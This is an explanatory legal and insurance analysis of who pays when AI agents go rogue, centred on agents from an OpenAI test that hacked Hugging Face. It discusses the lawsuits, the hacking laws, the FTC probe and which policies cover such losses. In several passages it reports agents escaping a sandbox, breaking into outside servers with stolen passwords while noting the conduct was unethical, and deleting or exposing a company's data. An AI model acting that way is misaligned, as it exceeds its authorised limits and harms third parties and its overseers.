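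The difficulty is proving intent. The federal law covers someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization, and the California law covers someone who acts "knowingly". According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, the models in the OpenAI test were told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. OpenAI intended the practice attacks, but there is no public evidence that anyone there wanted an attack on Hugging Face.

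A plaintiff has two ways around this. One is to rely on what the company's staff knew. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit, has taken this approach in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. California's law covers anyone who knowingly "causes" access as well as anyone who gains it directly. If a company lets a test continue after learning that agents are entering strangers' systems, a judge could find that it knowingly caused the next break-in. The argument is weaker if the staff knew only that agents had reached the internet.

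The other way to prove intent is to treat the agents' knowledge as the company's. LASST cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that some agents wrote in their reasoning that their conduct was out of scope and unethical. If a human employee had written this, a court might attribute the knowledge to the employer. But it is doubtful that a tool can know anything in the legal sense. AB 316 does not solve this problem, because it only bars a defense, and the plaintiff must still prove intent.

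The closest precedent is *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counted when a trading program made deals at absurd prices. The judges looked at the programmer's knowledge, but they stressed that the program did exactly what its code prescribed. An AI agent's code does not prescribe its actions in this way.

The federal law also expressly forbids lawsuits under it for negligently designed software. A victim who can prove only that a developer tested carelessly would have to sue for ordinary negligence, where the economic loss rule would be an obstacle.

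For the payroll company and its customers, the results are roughly as follows.

| Legal route | What is hardest to prove | Payroll company's $1 million | Customers' $2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Breach, and damage to property | Possible | Very unlikely |
| Product liability | That an in-house model was on the market | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Public nuisance | Interference with a public right | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
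| Hacking laws | Intent or knowledge | Possible, especially the $400,000 for investigation and repair | Unlikely |

### The lawsuits so far

Advocacy groups and governments have brought the public lawsuits over rogue agents. By early December 2026, no hacked organization appears to have sued for its losses.

LASST sued first, on September 29, in San Francisco Superior Court. It named as defendants OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and its linked nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarizes the complaint. LASST cannot sue directly under the hacking law because it does not own the computers that the agents entered. It sued instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice.

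Private plaintiffs who take this route cannot get damages. LASST asks for its legal fees and for court orders, including one forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization through its agents. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

LASST also has to show that it lost money or property itself. It counts as such a loss the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives LASST's argument some support. AB 316 may not help LASST, because it refers to harm to the plaintiff and the agents did not hack LASST.

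Public Citizen, a consumer group, and three other nonprofits brought the second lawsuit, dated November 12, against OpenAI and four competitors. It relies on the same competition law as the first, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow are counsel in both cases. But the new plaintiffs want much more, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, and the development of superintelligence, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

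Like LASST, these groups say they had to divert resources from other work. None of the companies immediately replied to the Associated Press, and none had filed a response in court by November 13. An order stopping a whole industry's research would be extraordinary.

California's own lawsuit, filed on November 16, is the most serious financially. Its consumer protection claims, brought under the Unfair Competition Law, are that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about the company's safeguards. The defendants are the same two OpenAI entities and 100 unnamed "Does", a convention that lets California plaintiffs add people or companies later.

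Bonta wants changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and the surrender of profits from the conduct. He also wants the court to restore money that individuals and organizations lost, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). That last request may not compensate hacked companies, because restitution under the competition law returns money or property that the defendant acquired through the unlawful practice. A customer who paid for ChatGPT because of a misleading safety promise might qualify. Hugging Face probably would not, because it paid investigators rather than OpenAI.

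The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of about 80 incidents is one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading statements separately, so the accusation of deception could cost far more than the break-ins. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. At the full $2,500, the same number of violations would cost each OpenAI defendant about $600 million.

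OpenAI replied through Pusateri that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, and would keep working with the attorney general's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI was transparent. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of obstructing his investigation and answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If the state obtains OpenAI's internal records and they become public in court, private victims who sue could also use them to prove what the company knew.

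Other states have moved more slowly. *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (MLex, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, telling it to preserve all materials about the Hugging Face intrusion. Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena, announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). On September 28, in its existing lawsuit over ChatGPT, Florida requested a temporary order against developing models without independent oversight. The states did not ask for money for the agents' victims in any of these three steps.

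### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts, according to an ABC News report cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, which Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

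Each FTC demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the investigation. The person also said the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify. Both claims come from Curi's article, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC has not accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the law.

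Even a successful case might produce little money at first. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the broad ban on unfair or deceptive acts. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way to get refunds for consumers. Companies usually settle by making binding promises, and they face large fines only if they break them. For now, the main costs are lawyers and staff time.

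### Why no victim has sued for damages

The proceedings ask for quite different things.

| Proceeding | Date | Remedy sought | Money for hacked organizations? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LASST v. OpenAI | September 29 | Court orders, legal fees | No |
| FTC investigation | Confirmed September 30 | None yet | No |
| Public Citizen and others v. five AI companies | November 12 | Court orders | No |
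| California v. OpenAI | November 16 | Court orders, penalties, restitution, profits | Possibly, but restitution fits their losses badly |

Whitmer told WIRED that Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff but was doing nothing, for what he called "structural reasons", so LASST had acted. Hugging Face depends on the goodwill of AI developers, and OpenAI cooperated with its investigation, so a lawsuit might hurt it more than the break-in did. It may also have settled privately, although nobody has reported a settlement.

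Victims generally have two years to sue under the federal hacking law and three under California's, so a victim of the July break-in could still sue in 2028 or 2029. The absence of lawsuits after five months is therefore weak evidence that none will ever reach insurers.

### Should developers pay without being at fault?

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn gives the traditional example of a tiger, whose owner is responsible in many places if it hurts anyone. In the invented case, strict liability would mean the payroll company didn't have to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done.

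The economic argument for strict liability concerns the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. The careful developer in the earlier calculation left a 2% chance of a $3 million loss, which is an expected loss of $60,000 per test. Strangers bear that cost under negligence, but strict liability that covers all the losses would shift it to the developer. The developer would then cancel any test worth less than $60,000 to it. It would also look for cheaper precautions that a court might not have thought to require.

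The Trump administration dislikes new AI rules but has begun to support liability. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new regulation. On October 9 President Trump's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm". The statement does not give victims a right to sue, and support for existing liability laws does not imply support for strict liability. Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws may not be strong enough.

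The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, could change this. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI publication Transformer. The bill would fit the Hugging Face break-in closely because it avoids the problem of intent, but it has only one Republican backer and is far from becoming law.

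Anthropic has taken a more limited position. In a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed, it asked lawmakers to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing precautions in advance. The quality of a company's safety plan would help determine whether it had taken reasonable care. This is much closer to negligence than to strict liability, since a developer with a good plan might owe nothing.

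Kahn's article raises the objections that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot monitor how people use it, switch it off or charge them for the risk, so it might stop publishing models if it had to pay for every break-in. But if open models were exempt, their victims could sue only the user, who may be impossible to find.

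The last objection concerns the supply chain. Suppose an airline tells an agent to find cheaper fuel and the agent hacks a supplier. The airline has little reason to supervise the agent if only the developer pays, and the developer has less reason to make the agent safe if only the airline pays. A developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to run the service itself so that it could control the agent.

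The law has not settled how to divide the damages. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it was still unclear whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. Contracts can move the cost between the developer and the airline, but they don't bind the supplier. In California, a victim can generally collect its whole economic loss from any one of the companies at fault, and the companies' insurers then argue over how much each owes.

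### The European rule

The European Union is about to introduce a form of strict liability for software. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. Free, open-source software is exempt when its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, which partly answers the objection about open models.

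The directive still does little for hacked companies, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers injuries, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. If an agent wiped someone's family photos, that person could claim, but the payroll company would have to rely on ordinary national law. The directive would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in even if the victim had been an individual, because OpenAI had not put the models on the market.

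## Which of a company's insurance policies would pay

A hacked company may still collect from its own insurer if it cannot make the developer pay. The company's insurer will usually pay sooner than the developer would, because the insurer does not need to know whose fault the break-in was. If the developer does have to pay, it will turn to its own insurers. Suppose a developer's agents escape from an internal test, enter another company's systems with stolen passwords, copy private files and stop its service for several days.

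No court appears to have decided which policies cover losses caused by a rogue AI agent, and insurers and policyholders may have barely begun to argue about it. Hughes (2026), in *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers*, quotes Dru Corfield of the law firm SDV Fenchurch as saying in early December that the firm had not yet seen a coverage issue of this kind. The answers below are therefore predictions based on common policy wording, and they assume that no policy has an AI exclusion.

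| Policy | Victim's own losses | What the developer owes the victim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Probably covered | Possibly covered, if the escape counts as a security failure |
| Technology errors and omissions | Not covered | Doubtful for an internal test, likelier for a product in use |
| General liability | Not covered | Doubtful, because data is not tangible property |
| Crime | Covered only for stolen money or goods | Not covered |
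| Media and intellectual property | Not covered | Covered only for claims about published or copied material |

The insurance broker Aon has reviewed more than 300 AI-related legal cases. Its 2023 fact sheet on AI, republished by the Food and Drink Federation, compares AI risks with eight kinds of policy. It lists most of those in the table, as well as product liability, employment, and directors' and officers' insurance, and says that a loss of financial assets requires a crime policy. The count of lawsuits suggests that AI losses will lead to claims under almost any kind of policy a company holds, though it doesn't show how often insurers paid. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide for companies' risk managers, Chubb also expects many AI incidents to lead to familiar claims for fraud, privacy breaches or negligent advice.

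### The victim's cyber policy

The victim's cyber insurance is the policy most likely to pay. The law firm Fenwick calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI losses for now. It typically pays for investigators, lawyers, data recovery and lost income when someone gains unauthorized access to the policyholder's computers. In the example, the agents' access was clearly unauthorized because the victim never let them in.

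Cyber insurance should cover a break-in by software as it would one by a person. Cyber insurers have for years paid for damage from computer worms, which also spread without a human at the keyboard. But some policies describe the attacker as a person or third party who acts maliciously. An insurer could argue that an agent is not a person, and that an agent looking for test answers is not acting maliciously. The victim would reply that the developer is the third party and the agent is its tool. That reply is weaker on malice, because the developer was not acting maliciously either. The victim still has the advantage, since courts generally resolve ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it.

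A company has a much weaker claim when its own agent does the damage. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's live databases in nine seconds, using a valid access token with too many permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies are written for losses caused by an intruder, and PocketOS had none. A Reuters article in Claims Journal gives a similar example, of an agent that has permission to fix flaws in a network but exploits one instead and exposes private data. In the same article, the chief executive of Armilla AI, which sells AI insurance, says the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker".

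Some cyber policies also cover "system failure", meaning an outage that nobody caused on purpose. This cover could help a company like PocketOS, although it often has a lower limit than the main policy. In *When AI goes off-script*, the law firm Browne Jacobson considers what triggers cover to be the central question for insurers after the Hugging Face break-in. The answer looks fairly easy for Hugging Face itself, but it is far less clear how the wording applies to the many companies that now give agents their passwords.

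Even a valid claim may pay less than the victim expects. Cyber policies usually cover lost income only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, so a claim for a short outage may pay nothing. Some policies also set a separate, lower limit for AI losses. Infosecurity Magazine describes a company with $5 million of cover that might receive $500,000 for an AI claim. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that cyber insurance typically excludes bodily injury, defamation and intellectual property infringement. A hospital would need other insurance to cover patients harmed during an outage.

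### The developer's technology and cyber policies

Technology errors and omissions insurance pays when a customer or someone else accuses a technology company of a mistake in its products or services. According to Risk & Insurance, insurers designed it for companies that supply AI tools, as developers do, rather than for companies that use them. These policies commonly cover products and services that the policyholder provides to others, often for a fee. The agents in the example were taking part in an internal test, so the insurer could argue that the developer was not providing a service to anyone.

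That objection does not apply if a paying customer was using the agent when it broke in. But the victim may well sue the customer along with the developer, and a company that merely uses agents, such as a bank or a parcel company, may never have bought technology cover.

Insurers could also question whether there was an error. Browne Jacobson stresses that OpenAI's agent did not malfunction, but broke in because that was the most efficient way to reach its goal. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event. Under a technology policy, however, the developer can point to the alleged errors of its staff, since any lawsuit will accuse them of isolating the agent poorly or missing warnings.

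The developer's cyber policy may pay instead, because cyber policies usually cover claims by others, commonly including claims over attacks that start from the policyholder's own network. Insurers wrote this cover for cases where a criminal takes over a company's computers and uses them to attack someone else. Agents that escape a sandbox and attack an outsider do something similar. The difficulty is again the word "unauthorized". The developer put the agents on its network and gave them work to do, so the insurer could argue that nobody broke into the developer's systems.

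Both kinds of policy usually exclude deliberate or criminal acts. The Casualty Actuarial Society cites an essay in which the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI agents lack intentions. If they are right, an agent's "decision" to hack cannot make the act intentional, so the insurer has to show what the developer's people intended. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI's staff intended only the practice attacks.

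The exclusion is more likely to defeat a claim if managers learned that agents were entering other people's systems and let the test continue. Many policies apply it only if senior executives knew, and only after a final court ruling. They also tend to cover a company when a rogue employee breaks the law without the executives' knowledge. An agent is not an employee, so a developer cannot be sure that this protection extends to a rogue agent. It would be sensible to ask the insurer to add rogue agents to the policy before the next test.

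### General liability, crime and media policies

General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage that result from an "occurrence", which these policies define as an accident. Under California law, a developer that supervised an AI agent badly could argue that a hack by the agent was an accident, even if it looked deliberate. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), the state's Supreme Court considered a construction company accused of negligently hiring and supervising an employee who sexually abused a child. The court held that the abuse could be an accident from the employer's point of view, even though the employee acted on purpose.

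The bigger obstacle is that the standard American policy excludes electronic data from its definition of tangible property, so wiped or copied files do not count as property damage. A claim for loss of use is more promising. In *Eyeblaster v. Federal Insurance* (2010), a federal appeals court found that a frozen computer could qualify as tangible property whose owner had lost the use of it. Since then, many insurers have added exclusions for data breaches, and some are now adding exclusions for AI. General liability would matter much more if agents caused physical harm. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* assigns physical harm caused by AI-based machinery to this type of policy. If an agent shut down a factory's cooling system and started a fire, general liability would probably be the first policy to look at.

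Insurers and policyholders can also disagree about how many "occurrences" there were. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses happened close together in time and place, but this gives little guidance when agents from one test attack servers on three continents over six weeks. The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan see the same difficulty in errors and omissions policies if an AI tool repeats a mistake. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers specify in the policy what makes a group of losses one occurrence, such as a single flawed dataset behind them all.

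Crime insurance pays for money, securities or goods that a thief takes from the policyholder. It doesn't pay what the policyholder owes to others, so it wouldn't help the developer. It wouldn't help the victim in the example either, because it doesn't cover indirect losses such as lost income and repair bills. If the agents had moved money out of the victim's bank account, the dispute would be over whether they had used fraud. In *G&G Oil v. Continental Western* (2021), Indiana's Supreme Court said that a ransomware attack is not automatically fraudulent, because a hacker may get in without facing any security measures or tricking anyone. An agent that uses a password from a public dataset is arguably in a similar position.

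In 2024, criminals impersonated executives of the engineering firm Arup in deepfake video calls and deceived staff into sending them about $25 million. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects that a claim like this could involve crime, cyber and social-engineering cover, and a dispute over whether the transfer was voluntary. The same dispute would arise if an AI agent persuaded an accounts clerk to pay a false invoice.

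Media insurance covers defamation, invasion of privacy and some copyright claims over published material, so it is a better fit for the false tip to the Philadelphia police than for a break-in. But if the agents publish the victim's private code, the victim may sue for copyright infringement or the loss of trade secrets, and the developer might claim on its media or intellectual property policy. Many of these policies exclude trade secrets, and some cover only material that the policyholder publishes as part of its business, which would not include stolen code.

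### Who pays in an $8 million break-in

In this invented example, the victim loses $8 million, made up of $2 million for investigators and repairs, $4.5 million in lost income, and $1.5 million for notifying and helping its customers. Its cyber policy has a $1 million retention, so the insurer pays $7 million. The insurer then seeks that $7 million from the developer by subrogation, and the victim claims the other $1 million.

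Subrogation gives the insurer only the rights that the victim had. If the victim cannot recover lost income in negligence because its loss is purely financial, its insurer cannot either. If the victim is a customer of the developer and accepted terms that cap the developer's liability at, say, $200,000, that cap may also bind its insurer. A victim that signs a release before its insurer has paid, perhaps to stay on good terms with the developer, may destroy the insurer's right to recover and lose its own payout.

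Subrogation may nevertheless produce the first lawsuit for damages over a rogue agent. Hugging Face has business reasons not to sue OpenAI, but an insurer that has just paid out $7 million has fewer. Cyber insurers seldom recover much from ordinary hackers, who are hard to find and often live abroad, but an AI developer is easy to find and has a lot of money.

Suppose the developer has a liability policy with a $2 million retention. Leaving legal fees aside, different parties could end up paying the $8 million.

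| Outcome | Victim bears | Victim's insurer bears | Developer bears | Developer's insurer bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer owes nothing | $1 million | $7 million | 0 | 0 |
| Developer owes $8 million and its insurer pays | 0 | 0 | $2 million | $6 million |
| Developer owes $8 million and its insurer refuses | 0 | 0 | $8 million | 0 |
| Developer settles for $4 million and its insurer pays | 0 | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |

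The last row assumes that the victim recovers its $1 million first, which is the usual rule in many American states unless the policy changes it. The victim's insurer then gets the remaining $3 million of the settlement. If the two instead shared the money in proportion to their losses, the victim would get $500,000 and the insurer $3.5 million.

The developer's insurer has two good grounds for refusing to pay, besides the fact that this was an internal test. One is prior knowledge. Claims-made policies usually exclude problems that the policyholder knew about before the policy began and should have expected to lead to a claim. If the policy began on July 1 and the developer's staff had seen agents reach the internet in late May, the insurer will ask who knew and how serious it looked. Warnings that help the victim prove negligence could therefore also leave the developer without insurance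 to pay the claim.

The other ground is a false answer on the application form. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the manufacturer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a second check on users who log in. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. An AI developer also risks losing its policy if it falsely tells its insurer that it monitors every test around the clock.

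All of this might make no difference to a very large developer. If its retention were $10 million instead of $2 million, it would bear the whole $8 million even if its policy covered the claim. Its insurers would pay only if several victims claimed at once or legal fees counted towards the retention.

### Silent AI cover

In almost all of these cases, any payment would come from a policy that does not mention AI. This is called silent AI cover. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) compares it to "silent cyber", the unintended cover for cyber losses that insurers had to confront in their traditional policies a decade ago.

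In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world, and the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that were not written as cyber insurance. Its insurers relied on an exclusion for acts of war, because the malware was widely attributed to Russia. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled. By then, the Lloyd's of London insurance market had begun to make its insurers state whether property policies covered cyber losses. The Merck case suggests why silent cover, where a policy doesn't say whether it covers a risk, worries insurers more than customers. Customers may benefit from it if they can afford several years of litigation.

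Silent AI may be harder to match to a policy. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed or part of the background, and each description may point to a different policy. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Three people independently classified each combination as covered, silent, excluded or not addressed. In one silent case, it is unclear whether feeding an AI system hidden malicious instructions counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer. The study relies on what insurers say in public, so it shows where disputes are likely, not how often insurers will pay.

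The estimate that over 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent comes from the July 2026 study by Cristian Trout and 36 co-authors. Trout, the lead author, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. His co-authors include four people from the insurer QBE, three from Aon, and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a note, only Trout necessarily endorses everything in the study, and the authors' employers do not necessarily endorse any of it.

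The study takes the 90% figure from Aon's *AI Fact Sheet 2026* and gives no calculation. It dates the figure to March 2026, but its bibliography gives December 31, 2025 as the date the fact sheet was accessed. This may be a clerical error. A more serious problem is that the study, in the same sentence as the figure, quotes a trade article's statement that the managers of insurers' portfolios "have no data" on their exposure to AI. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate a precise share of a total that insurers do not know. The study also does not explain whether "exposure" means premiums, policy limits or expected losses.

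The figure is probably still roughly right. AI-specific policies are rare, and their highest limits are about $50 million, according to the study. Ordinary policies cover far larger sums, so they must carry most of the exposure unless insurers have excluded it. The figure is better cited as "most" than as a measurement.

Rajiv Dattani, a founder of AIUC who co-wrote the study, responded to the objection that such warnings help to sell AI insurance by saying that legal liability was already holding back the use of AI at larger companies. "Businesses cannot adopt AI unless they know the risk has been quantified and managed," PYMNTS quotes him as saying. This explains why customers might want the product, but does not really answer the charge of self-interest. The study's list of the practical problems that silent cover causes is a better answer, because those problems would exist whoever sold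 the alternative. Insurers do not charge for the risk, cannot see which customers bring it, and do not learn from their losses because the claims are scattered across several departments. Both sides also face a legal battle after every large loss.

### How insurers are changing cyber wording

Cyber insurers are mostly trying to resolve their policies' silence on AI by confirming that they will pay. Infosecurity Magazine describes new clauses under which a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. In late August, Claims Journal reported that three large insurers were reviewing and adapting their wording, based on interviews with analysts and eight executives at major companies.

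QBE has made the strongest commitment. Its policies continue to cover losses when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident, according to Serene Davis, its global head of cyber. It has also been adding protection for certain new AI risks. Davis calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", but a study that four QBE employees helped to write says agentic AI "isn't just more cyber". It points out that AI agents, unlike security software, can be talked into misbehaving and, unlike a company's employees, can all receive the same faulty update on the same day.

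Beazley, a British insurer, told reporters that companies want AI risks included in their broad cyber policies and that it was developing new cover as the risks emerged. Ryan Kratz, head of North American cyber at MSIG USA, said only that insurers would have to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to find flaws and attack on its own. The article doesn't quote a new clause from any of the three insurers, and a court would read the clause itself. QBE's promise would help the victim in the $8 million example, who suffered a conventional break-in, but it might not help PocketOS.

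Two large brokers broadly agree. Claims Journal quotes Greg Eskins of Marsh as saying that underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover, recognize the need for a product that covers these events. Aon's *AI Risk 2026* finds that insurers are not responding with broad exclusions. Brokers earn money by arranging insurance, so they have some reason to be optimistic about coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, reported that insurers in some parts of the market were discussing exclusions, mainly for cases where the failure of one AI model affects many companies at once.

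Fenwick's lawyers warn customers not to look only for the word "exclusion". An insurer can remove coverage for AI losses without mentioning AI, by redefining a term such as "computer system" or "security failure". In the example, a new definition of unauthorized access that required a human intruder would cost the victim $7 million.

### Money that no policy can pay

The law forbids insurers from paying some debts, whatever they have promised. California's Insurance Code has two such rules that matter for rogue agents.

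Section 533, which Justia reproduces, frees an insurer from paying for a loss that the policyholder caused by a "wilful act", but not for one caused by the negligence of the policyholder or its agents. The legislature was thinking of human agents. Courts read the rule into every policy, but they have applied it narrowly, and even recklessness generally doesn't count as wilful. An insurer can also usually cover a company that is liable only because someone else acted wilfully.

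The laws against hacking suit a hacked company's case best, but they require proof that the developer acted knowingly or intentionally. If the victim proves this, it may also prove a wilful act, and then the developer's insurer owes nothing. A victim that wants insurance money therefore has a reason to accuse the developer of negligence instead. The insurance matters a great deal if the developer is a startup with $3 million in the bank, but less if it is a company as rich as OpenAI, which can pay the victim itself. California also bars insurance for punitive damages, which juries award to punish especially bad conduct.

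Section 533.5 applies more directly to California's lawsuit against OpenAI. It bans insurance for fines, penalties and restitution in the state's unfair-competition cases, whether or not the policy mentions the rule, according to the current text published by Counsel Stack. OpenAI would have to pay any such penalties itself, whether they came to $400,000 or hundreds of millions of dollars.

More unusually, the section also bans insurers from taking on a duty to defend such a lawsuit. Horvitz & Levy's *Adir International, LLC v. Starr Indemnity and Liability Co* (2021) describes a federal appeals court's 2021 decision to enforce this ban. The attorney general had sued a retailer for unfair competition and false advertising. The retailer's insurer, Starr, paid for its defense until March 2019, when the attorney general warned Starr in writing that paying was illegal. The retailer argued that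 the ban violated its right to a lawyer. The court disagreed because the ban only takes away one source of money for legal fees, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. Mayer Brown reports that the court also rejected the argument that the ban applied only to the part of the case about money.

OpenAI should therefore expect to pay for its own defense against the unfair competition claims. It is less clear whether the ban also applies to the nuisance claim. The ban covers "any claim" in an action under the competition law, so insurers may argue that it extends to everything in the state's complaint. OpenAI could reply that the nuisance claim rests on other laws and would be insurable if the state had filed it separately.

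The ban also applies only to cases brought by California's attorney general, district attorneys, city prosecutors and county counsel. In *Mt. Hawley Ins. Co. v. Lopez* (2013), reported by Counsel Stack, a state appeals court held that the ban did not prevent an insurer from defending a doctor against federal criminal charges. By the same reasoning, it should not apply to cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission or by the nonprofit groups that have sued under the same competition law. OpenAI's insurers may therefore be allowed to pay for lawyers against the nonprofits but not against the state, even though some of the accusations are much the same. But their policies may not cover the nonprofits' lawsuits at all, because the nonprofits want court orders and many liability policies cover only claims for damages.

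If the state wins on public nuisance, OpenAI may have to pay to remove the danger, and its insurers could dispute that bill too. The three companies that lost California's lead paint case all asked their insurers to cover it. In 2022 a California court ruled against ConAgra because its predecessor had promoted the paint while knowing of the danger, which was a wilful act under section 533. A New York court ruled in favor of NL Industries the same year. In 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court ruled against Sherwin-Williams because money to prevent future harm is not "damages". A California court would probably follow the ConAgra decision, so if the state proves that OpenAI knew how dangerous its tests were, insurers could use the same evidence to refuse to pay.

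## Whether a chief executive can be held personally liable

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported three views from the insurance industry on whether an AI company's chief executive would be personally liable for a rogue agent. Tim Rayner of Verisk said the chief executive is liable because control was absent. Kevin Kalinich of Aon thought liability would depend on whether executives had used reasonable business judgment in what they said about their products. Aki Hussain, who runs the insurer Hiscox, thought it was too early to tell.

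Hussain is right that no court has decided such a case. But courts have for decades heard cases against executives whose companies sold contaminated food, built unsafe aircraft or lost customers' data, and those cases show fairly clearly what a plaintiff would have to prove. They mostly contradict Rayner's view and fit Kalinich's better, although Kalinich combines two rules that courts keep separate.

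None of the three lawsuits over rogue agents names Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The first plaintiff, the nonprofit LASST, argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. That argument concerns the company's responsibility, not Altman's. Florida's older lawsuit over ChatGPT does name Altman, and the state has begun to cite the escapes as evidence in that case.

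### Claims by a hacked company

A corporation is a separate legal person, so it is responsible for its own debts. If a developer owes $1 million to a payroll company that its agent hacked, the payroll company normally can't collect from the developer's chief executive unless it shows that the chief executive personally did something wrong.

California's Supreme Court set out the basic rule in *United States Liability Insurance v. Haidinger-Hayes* (1970). Officers and directors are liable for a company's wrongs if they ordered, authorized or took part in them, but not merely because of their position. In *Frances T. v. Village Green* (1986), the same court held that directors can also be liable for the result if they know or should know of a danger under their control and carelessly fail to act. A woman had put up outdoor lights at her condominium after a burglary, and the board of the owners'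 association made her disconnect them. An intruder attacked her in her home that night. The court let her sue the directors personally, but she still had to show that a sensible person who knew what they knew would have acted differently.

Suppose the payroll company obtains the developer's internal emails. If they show that the chief executive approved another test after staff had warned that agents were entering strangers' computers, the claim is strong. If they show only that the chief executive cut the security budget, the claim is much weaker, because many budget cuts never hurt anyone. If the warnings stopped two levels below the chief executive, the payroll company would have to argue that those warnings should have reached the chief executive.

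It would also have trouble recovering purely financial losses. The 1970 case was against the president of an insurance agency whose low prices had cost an insurer money. The court found the agency liable but not the president, and observed that this kind of personal liability had mostly been limited to physical injuries. A hospital patient harmed by an AI agent would therefore have a better claim against an executive than a company with a repair bill would.

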